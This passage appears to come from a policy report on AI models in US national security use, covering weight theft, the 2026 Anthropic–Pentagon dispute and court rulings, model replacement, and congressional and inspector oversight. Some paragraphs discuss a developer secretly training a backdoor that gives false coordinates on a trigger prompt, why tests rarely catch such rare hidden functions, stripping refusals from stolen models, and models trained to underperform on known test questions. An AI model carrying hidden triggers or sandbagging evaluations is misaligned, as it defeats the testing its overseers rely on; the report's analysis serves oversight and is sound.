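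The theft of a less restricted model would probably be only a little worse than the theft of a public version. EdgeRunner removed most refusals from its model with freely available software, and a thief could do the same to the public one. That would make the model somewhat less accurate, which the thief could avoid by stealing a version that the developer had carefully retrained for the military. If the Pentagon had also trained the model on classified reports, the secrets in its weights could matter far more than its lower rate of refusals.

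Theft of a model's weights would be hard to notice because copying them leaves the original in place. The best chance of detecting it is while the copy is being taken out. If the only link to a less secret network carried one megabyte a second, transferring a terabyte would take more than 11 days, long enough for an alarm to go off. Carrying the weights out on a drive is much faster, so the host should encrypt them and require two people to be present whenever anyone handles them. The government might well classify a theft it discovered, and then only the developer's cleared staff could be told about it.

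Every additional copy of a model's weights has to be protected, and copies in the field are the most exposed. An enemy who shoots down a drone or captures a laptop may get the small model stored on it. Weights on a secret network may still be safer than those in the developer's own data centre, which has to stay connected to millions of customers.

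## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits on Claude, bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The dispute is the clearest test so far of what a government may do to a supplier that keeps limits the government rejects, and two federal courts have given different answers.

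### From negotiation to deadline

Talks over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil began in autumn 2025. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, traded draft contract terms by email. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described these private negotiations as respectful. Amodei wrote in January that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

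Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The publicity mattered later because the courts disagreed about whether the government had acted against Anthropic for its contract terms or for discussing them publicly.

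Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a department that feared sabotage by Anthropic would have little reason to force the company to supply Claude, and they make more sense as pressure to sign.

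Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then posted an order for his department to designate Anthropic. He also forbade any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from paying for Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose this restriction.

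### The designation and the removal order

Hegseth announced his decision before officials had produced the analysis meant to support it. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

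Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which dates from 2010, allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive Pentagon systems. Section 4713 of title 41, from 2018, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over suppliers of information technology. Congress required challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California.

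In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It reasoned that financial harm to one company weighed less than the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude all summer. Lin's order would not have stopped the removal anyway, because she let the department choose other suppliers by lawful means.

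### Two rulings

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Question | Were Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation lawful? | Was the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain lawful? |
| Finding on risk | No articulable reason to expect sabotage by Anthropic | "Ample support" for a national security risk |
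| Finding on speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Finding on notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The government won, 2 to 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise "subvert" it. An American company that negotiates openly over a contract is hard to describe as an adversary, and Lin held that Congress was aiming at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Section 4713 instead refers to "any person", which certainly includes Anthropic, and uses "otherwise manipulate" rather than "subvert".

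It is harder to say whether Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude. The word can mean controlling how something works, which a developer does whenever it trains a model. But in the statute it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which suggests that Congress meant hostile acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's words show it had different threats in mind.

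Differences between the statutes can't explain why the courts disagreed about speech, since the First Amendment is the same in both. Lin relied on what officials had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also pointed out that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

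The Pentagon probably acted from both motives. It is unlikely to have excluded Anthropic on 3 March if the company had signed on 27 February, which supports the majority. But the government also told Lin it feared that Anthropic would secretly train its own policies into Claude whatever the contract said, and a signature wouldn't have removed that danger. The refusal to sign therefore explains well why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but less well why it called Anthropic a security risk.

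Lin also found faults in the procedure. Congress requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but she found only boilerplate on this point. A Pentagon regulation assigns the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. Whoever is right about Anthropic, an official in the middle of a frustrating negotiation is poorly placed to judge whether the other side is a threat.

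The government had a better argument about subcontractors. If the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, a defence contractor could still sell it a product with Claude built in. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts over $45,000 with barred suppliers. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and a contractor may well buy Claude as one. The Pentagon may therefore have needed a stronger power to remove Claude from its supply chain than to stop buying it. Michael's memorandum didn't mention this problem.

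### Installed models and future versions

The judges also differed over a technical question. After the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, its lawyers said the company might "poison" the next version before delivery.

A developer could change how the next version of a model behaves, either openly or secretly. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. A new version trained this way might refuse a task that the old one performed, even if no one at Anthropic intended to obstruct the military. A saboteur might secretly train the model to give false coordinates whenever a prompt mentions a particular place.

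Tests are much better at finding ordinary refusals than hidden sabotage. If a new version refused 2% of targeting requests, a tester who tried 500 of them would almost certainly see at least one refusal. But if a hidden function affected one prompt in 100,000, a test of 5,000 prompts would have about a 5% chance of triggering it.

The appeals court majority gave most weight to refusals. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget the "kill switch" and consider that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Unpredictability is a problem for a commander, but the Pentagon can catch many refusals in its own tests before it approves a new version. A hidden function would be far more dangerous, but any developer could add one.

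The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on trust. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The two courts also interpreted the Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation differently. The majority wrote that the dispute left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that nobody had identified any step Anthropic took to stop that use.

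Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in Washington. He is right that a military can't base its plans on software that may refuse a task. But a written ban is one of the easier kinds of uncertainty to manage, because planners can read it in advance and use another tool for the forbidden task.

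### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. A "not" is probably missing from the summary, since the majority ruled for the government on that point.

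On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress requires. The statute allows a secretary to delay notice for an urgent national security interest, so the dispute is partly about whether the matter was urgent. Michael's friendly email of 4 March makes urgency harder for the government to argue.

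The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive branch. These cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but predicting whether it will do so again also requires counting the rulings it left alone.

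Other suppliers have reason to follow the outcome. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, though by then Lin had blocked most of the measures. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that the appeals ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. A small company that can't afford two lawsuits might accept the government's terms.

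For now, the section 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of the Pentagon and contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere, including with civilian agencies and with defence contractors whose use of Claude is unrelated to the military.

### How the removal went

Agencies quickly removed Claude from unclassified networks. On the day of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block the tools with a firewall. Most of these tools were chat services, and employees could write summaries themselves, as they had before.

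Removing the model was harder where an agency had built its own software on it. The news site FedScoop reported that NASA had two chatbots based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of them planned for work with controlled unclassified information, and that it wasn't clear whether either had another model to switch to. NASA said it would use the six-month phase-out.

The Pentagon had no approved substitute ready on classified networks when Hegseth gave the order. The air campaign against Iran began at almost the same time, and the military very likely used Claude in it. So for months the department relied in wartime on a product that Michael had called an unacceptable threat to national security. This shows how little freedom the Pentagon had to act on his warning, but it doesn't prove that the warning was insincere, because removing a tool in the middle of a war is also dangerous.

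Michael said on 10 September, more than a week after the 180 days ran out, that about 90% of the classified work had moved. At the average pace until then, the rest would have taken another three weeks, which fits the Pentagon's aim of finishing by October. But the last systems are often the hardest to move, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it finished. Michael's figure is also hard to interpret, since he might have been counting users, prompts or programs.

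Parts of the department may still have been using Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic began offering its new model Mythos to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started to deploy it about six weeks after the order to remove Anthropic's products from every system. She treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials didn't really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

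### What an agency should plan before replacing a model

An agency first needs a list of everything that depends on the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that engineers have to remove each integration separately. Staff may have spent months adjusting a program's instructions to suit one model, and the replacement model may respond to them differently. If Claude returned dates as "3 March" and the new model returns "03/03", a database could reject every record or, worse, file some under the wrong day.

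If a command has 100 programs that use the model, and each takes an engineer three weeks to adapt and two weeks to test, the work totals 500 engineer-weeks. Twenty engineers would need 25 weeks, or 175 days, which leaves five days of a 180-day deadline for everything else. On a classified network, the agency can't easily hire more engineers because they all need clearances.

Comparing the two models also takes many tests. If the old model made mistakes in 2% of tasks and the new one makes them in 3%, the error rate has risen by half, but a tester who gave each model 100 tasks would probably see no clear difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, the tester would need about 3,800 tasks for each model. Collecting these tasks, with checked answers, is much easier while the old model is still running. The agency can then run both models side by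 side for a few weeks and have people examine the cases where they disagree.

Contractors are harder to deal with because an agency may not know where they have used Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted that industry groups complained of a "compliance crisis", with no clear guidance on products that contain Anthropic-assisted work. The right response depends on how the contractor used Claude.

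| The contractor's use | What removal takes | How the agency can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The product calls Claude while it runs | Switching to another model and retesting the product | From the product's network connections or design documents |
| Claude wrote some of the product's code | Reviewing the code, or rewriting it under a strict ban | Usually only by asking the contractor |
| Staff used Claude to draft a report or design | Rechecking the work, if it matters enough | Only by asking, and staff may not remember |

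Suppose a company sells the Air Force a program for scheduling aircraft repairs, and Claude wrote 60,000 of its 200,000 lines. If the program doesn't call Claude while it runs, Anthropic's later decisions can't affect it, and reviewers can inspect the code as they would a human programmer's. Making the company rewrite those lines would be expensive and might introduce new faults. Banning live use of the model and requiring a security review of the code it had already written would be more sensible. An agency should put the distinction between live use and existing code in its contracts, along with a duty to disclose live use, before any dispute with a supplier.

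The agency also needs a second model that has already passed its tests and been authorised on the same network. Keeping a backup costs money even in years when the agency doesn't need it, and staff who never use it won't know how it fails. The agency could have one office work entirely on the backup for a week each year and record any problems.

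## Oversight by Congress, inspectors and the public

Most of what the public knows about Claude on classified networks came out because Anthropic sued. Suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms have little reason to sue, so others will have to check how their models are used. Some of them need to be outside the unit that uses the model, because a commander who ordered a questionable search is unlikely to report it.

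### Who can look, and what they can demand

| Overseer | Access on unclassified networks | Access on classified networks | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency officials, such as privacy officers and lawyers | Usually logs and settings | The same, if they have the clearance and a need to know | Depends on the backing of the agency's head |
| Inspector general | Nearly all records | Nearly all, but the defense secretary can block some audits | Can subpoena companies' records; can only recommend changes |
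| Congressional committee | What the agency provides, or the committee subpoenas | The same, but few staff have the highest clearances | Subpoenas, budgets and new laws |
| Court | Evidence relevant to a case | The same, but the government can claim that a trial would expose state secrets | Binding orders, if someone with the right to sue does so |
| Government testers | Systems they have orders to test | The same, with clearances | Little, unless a law requires their approval |
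| Independent evaluators | Public models; government versions by invitation | By invitation, with clearances | None |
| Press and public | Records released on request, and leaks | Mostly blacked-out pages, and leaks | Can sue for records |

Inspectors general probably have the best combination of independence and access. They work inside an agency but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena documents from companies, which could include a host's logs. But the law lets the defense secretary block an audit that needs access to operational plans or intelligence, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

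If a headquarters used a model on GenAI.mil to track union organisers near a base, a clerk who noticed could show the prompts to an investigator without a clearance. A reporter could request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency might withhold some to protect privacy. The organisers could sue if they found out.

On SIPRNet, the military's secret network, the clerk could lawfully describe the search only to people entitled to hear it, such as the inspector general's cleared staff or a congressional committee. A reporter would probably get blacked-out pages, and the organisers would probably never find out about the search. Even a strong suspicion might not be enough for a court to hear their case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law by journalists, lawyers and others because they couldn't show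 that the government was about to intercept their communications.

The inspector general also gives a developer's cleared staff somewhere to report misuse that they may not be allowed to describe to their own managers.

Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, without a background investigation. Their staff, who do most of the detailed reading, need clearances. A committee also has to know what to ask for. If nobody tells it that a command uses a model to rank targets, it won't subpoena the records of how often officers rejected the model's suggestions.

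### Rules that exempt national security systems

M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets the main rules for AI in ordinary federal work. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and keep people in charge of them. But the memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

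This exemption covers national security systems, which federal law defines as systems that are used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or that hold classified information. Every classified network therefore qualifies, and so do some unclassified systems, such as one that sends orders to ships. Routine systems for payroll, logistics or personnel don't qualify unless they hold classified information.

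It is hard to say whether M-25-21 covers GenAI.mil, because staff use the portal for both routine administration and planning. M-25-21 could cover a sergeant's use of it to sort leave requests, but may not cover a planner's work. If the Pentagon treated the whole portal as a national security system, much routine office work would also be exempt. Overseers should therefore ask the Pentagon to state in writing how it classifies the portal.

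### The 2024 memorandum and what replaced it

National security systems had their own AI rules. President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights like free speech. It also listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing their risks. The framework required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses, which an inspector could have used as a starting point.

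These rules are no longer in force. In June 2026 Trump's memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, though it isn't named. EPIC, a privacy group, points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contains no equivalent. Some agencies may still have internal rules based on the old framework, because NSPM-11 has them revise their policies only after new guidance comes out.

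The new guidance was due within 90 days, by 3 September. It is supposed to match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate" and include reporting requirements. NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to publish it, and it is unclear whether officials met the deadline. A classified annex was due on the same day.

NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following the rules. But these bans are harder to check than a list of specific prohibited uses would be. If a list banned searches based only on attendance at a protest, an inspector could look at a search and see whether it broke that rule. Deciding whether surveillance is "unlawful" may take a team of lawyers, and the agency's own lawyers will probably already have approved it.

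EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", even though many constitutional protections also apply to noncitizens in the United States. The wording doesn't remove those protections, but an official who relied on it might check only whether a search affected citizens.

Some of the reporting under NSPM-11 stays inside the executive branch. If an agency waives the rule against dealing with companies that repeatedly defy the policy, its head must tell two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't mention telling Congress. It also defines "AI incident response", which covers malfunctions, attacks and data leaks, but doesn't use the term again in its public text. The annex or the new guidance may use it.

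Trump justified the change by saying that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". The framework didn't stop adoption. Anthropic and its partners announced that Claude was available on a secret-level system two weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, and the Pentagon made its agreements with eight companies while the framework was still formally in force. The framework may have delayed other projects, but an inventory and a short list of prohibited uses seem a small burden in return for knowing what agencies are doing.

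### Warren's ten questions

Senator Elizabeth Warren had been asking the Pentagon about its AI contracts since March, and she called for hearings after NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. On 6 July she sent Hegseth ten questions, many of them in several parts, and asked for answers by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

Warren (2026) asked for the full contract terms agreed with each of the eight companies in the May announcement, and for an explanation of any differences. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms that it hadn't offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. The answers would help settle whether the Pentagon objected to the limits Anthropic wanted or to the company itself.

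Other questions concern how the Pentagon chose its suppliers. Warren asked why it had picked Reflection, which had no public model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. She presented no evidence of such a conversation.

The remaining questions are about use, including whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets and how it checks the results, whether it analyses bulk data about Americans, whether it buys location data, and whether the contracts allow "incidental" surveillance of people who weren't the target.

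The Pentagon could answer much of this without helping an enemy. For example, it could say whether it buys commercial location data without naming the broker or the purpose. The names of the tools used at each stage of targeting are more sensitive, because an enemy who knew them could study how those tools fail. Hegseth could reasonably give those names in a classified briefing, but Warren then couldn't repeat them in public.

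It is unclear whether Hegseth replied. A single senator in the minority party can't force him to, because only committees issue subpoenas and the majority controls them. Warren complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". The Intercept's lawsuit later produced heavily redacted parts of OpenAI's contract, so the outlet may have learned more about the wording than Warren did from her letter.

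### What Congress already receives

Congress has more influence when it writes a reporting requirement into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it passes every year. The fiscal year 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the main ones, along with reporting requirements from earlier years.

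| Subject | What the Pentagon owes Congress | When |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons | A written, unclassified notice with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of each waiver |
| Changes to the directive | A briefing | Within 30 days of each change |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | A report on approvals and deployments | Every year through 2029 |
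| Security rules for AI contractors | A progress update | By 16 June 2026 |
| Policy on advanced AI | A report from a committee of senior officials | By 31 January 2027 |
| Assessment of AI models | Briefings as the work reaches set milestones | Method due by June 2027, assessments by January 2028 |

The requirement that the Pentagon assess its major AI systems comes closest to a check on the models themselves, but the Pentagon has about two years from the act's passage to finish. By January 2028, it may have replaced every model it was using when the act passed.

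It also leaves out some systems where the stakes may be highest, because it covers only "major" systems, defined as those that at least 500 people in the department use in a year. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a targeting tool with 60 users would not, even if those users approved hundreds of strikes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon plans to assess such systems. A better threshold would also include any system that helps to choose targets or searches Americans' records in bulk, regardless of how many people use it.

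The committee on advanced AI has no dedicated staff or budget. Its members had until 1 April 2026 to set it up, but as of the end of June there was no public sign that they had. They may have met the deadline anyway, because the law doesn't require them to announce the committee's creation.

According to Lawfare, the 2026 act separately requires each intelligence agency to track qualities of its AI such as effectiveness, safety and fairness. If an agency does this well, an inspector could use its records to see whether a model got worse after an update.

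### Bills for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the 2027 act went further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require AI-enabled and autonomous systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would run a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would cover.

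The records of target selection may be the most useful part for overseers. An investigator could use them to compare a model's recommendations with what an officer approved, and to see how long the officer took. The repository would help less with some civilian deaths. If software ranks a school as a likely barracks and an officer approves the strike, the unit may record a human error, or no error at all, and never report a software failure. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also see important gaps in senators' proposals for protecting civilians.

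Much of the language in the committee's draft came from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, so it would do little about purchased location data.

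The draft also gives more work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both, the office would probably have to skip some systems or test them less thoroughly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a tech advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons to give a person at least a few seconds to think before approving a strike, Axios reported in April. Compliance would be easy to audit if the software recorded the time spent on each decision. But five seconds is very short, and an officer who spent only 12 seconds on each target would comply. The group also wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, which would require far more technical staff than congressional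 committees have.

In the House, a draft from the Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so incident reporting has support in both chambers. The draft also included a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to the policy on autonomous systems.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, when the 2027 act was not yet law. The bill includes a section on the deputy directors of the operational testing office and the availability of the office's annual reports. The Senate committee's AI rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

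### The White House framework for testing new models

The government has also arranged to test frontier models before their public release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government for up to 30 days before giving "trusted partners" access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. These partners include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the early access to fix weaknesses in their own software.

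The government decides which models to ask for by measuring how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The tests and the threshold are classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

By early August the framework that puts the order into practice was finished but unpublished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the document isn't classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The test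 questions should be kept secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but there seems to be much less reason to withhold an unclassified description of the procedure from the public.

This testing assesses whether a model could help hackers if its developer released it. It is not oversight of government use, because testers don't check what a military analyst does with the model a year later or whether its classified version has weaker filters. A model could fall below the hacking threshold and still be bad at distinguishing fuel lorries from missile launchers.

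Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Mythos and that NSPM-11 allows a waiver for it. The agency also helps to judge how dangerous such models are. Relying on one for its own work may make its testers more expert, but it is another reason for someone else to check their results.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving that job to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal concerns tests before release, but the centres could also test models already installed on classified networks. Because the government funds the centres, they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the Pentagon.

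### System cards, state laws and the EU AI Act

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities, risks and test results. A card for the public version is weak evidence about a government version with different training or filters. Anthropic gave an assurance about Claude Gov's safety testing but no scores with it. A developer could add a page to the card stating whether a government version exists and whether its training, filters or usage policy differ. This would not reveal secrets about how an agency uses the model.

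California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. That could arguably include a version retrained for intelligence work. But the law lets developers leave out details to protect national security, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. States can regulate the companies but have no power to inspect a Pentagon network.

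The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a contractor. The exemption depends on the purpose, so a system isn't automatically exempt because it runs on a secret network. If an army lent its image-recognition system to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the act would apply to that use. A developer that sells a model to the European public also keeps its duties under the act for that model, even if an army buys it too. But European governments decide how to oversee their own militaries' use of AI, because the EU's treaties leave national security to them.

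### What the government could publish

Some secrecy is justified. If the Pentagon published the prompts its filters miss, an enemy's spy inside the department would know how to avoid detection. If it revealed that a command was still running a model with a known flaw, a foreign intelligence service could plant documents to exploit it. Even a list of the subjects a model refuses to help with could show an enemy which tasks a unit has to do by hand.

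Broad categories and yearly totals are much less useful to an enemy. A report of 41 confirmed cases of misuse, nine involving Americans' personal data, would not help anyone evade a filter. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general made a similar disclosure, of 12 cases of deliberate misuse at the agency. American intelligence agencies also publish yearly statistics on some of their surveillance, including estimates of how many foreigners they target under one major programme.

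In M-24-10, the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, the Biden administration's budget office told agencies to publish totals for some AI uses they didn't have to list individually, including uses at the Pentagon. That rule also excluded national security systems, but it shows that officials considered a total publishable even where a full list wasn't.

Even totals can reveal sensitive information. A sudden rise in one month might point to a secret operation, and a count of one might identify the person involved. Publishing the totals once a year, after a delay, and reporting small numbers as "fewer than five" would remove most of this risk.

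A bigger problem is that raw counts make agencies look better if they don't look for misuse. Suppose two agencies each handle ten million prompts a year. The first reports 40 cases of misuse and the second reports 2. Each had trusted staff plant 20 fake cases, of which the first agency's reviewers caught 16 and the second's caught 1. The first agency catches about 80% of misuse, so it probably had about 50 real cases. The second catches about 5%, so its 2 reports suggest about 40. The second estimate is very rough because it depends on the one planted case that reviewers caught, but it shows that the second agency's staff aren't necessarily better behaved. Anyone who publishes incident counts should publish the detection rate beside them.

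### A checklist for overseers

The middle column lists what a cleared overseer, such as an inspector general or a committee's staff, should be able to obtain for any deployment. The last column gives a version that an agency could normally publish, though the agency could often publish more about a deployment on an unclassified network.

| Subject | For cleared overseers | For the public |
|---|---|---|
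| Models in use | Every version, where it runs and since when | The developers, and whether their models run on classified networks |
| Legal status | The decision to treat the system as a national security system, with reasons | The rules the agency follows |
| Contract | The full text, including the sections on safeguards and oversight | The limits on use, and who can change the filters |
| Differences from the public model | Changes to training and filters, with refusal rates by subject | Which layers of safeguard differ |
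| Tests | Methods, error rates and the conditions of approval | Who ran the tests, and whether anyone independent repeated them |
| Approved uses | Each use, with the name of the official responsible | Broad categories, and a list of prohibited uses |
| Waivers | Each waiver, its reason and its end date | The number each year |
| Access and logs | Who can use the model, who reads the logs and how long the agency keeps them | The office that reviews alerts |
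| Incidents | Records of each case and what the agency did about it | Yearly totals by type, with the detection rate |
| Targeting | Review times, rejected suggestions and mistaken strikes | Whether the agency uses AI to choose targets, and civilian deaths linked to it |

When an agency can't supply an item, the overseer should find out whether the item is secret or doesn't exist. If it is secret, a clearance or a closed briefing can solve the problem. A missing record is worse, and this has already happened. The military couldn't tell whether it had used AI in the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Before any future strike, someone has to require that a record be kept.
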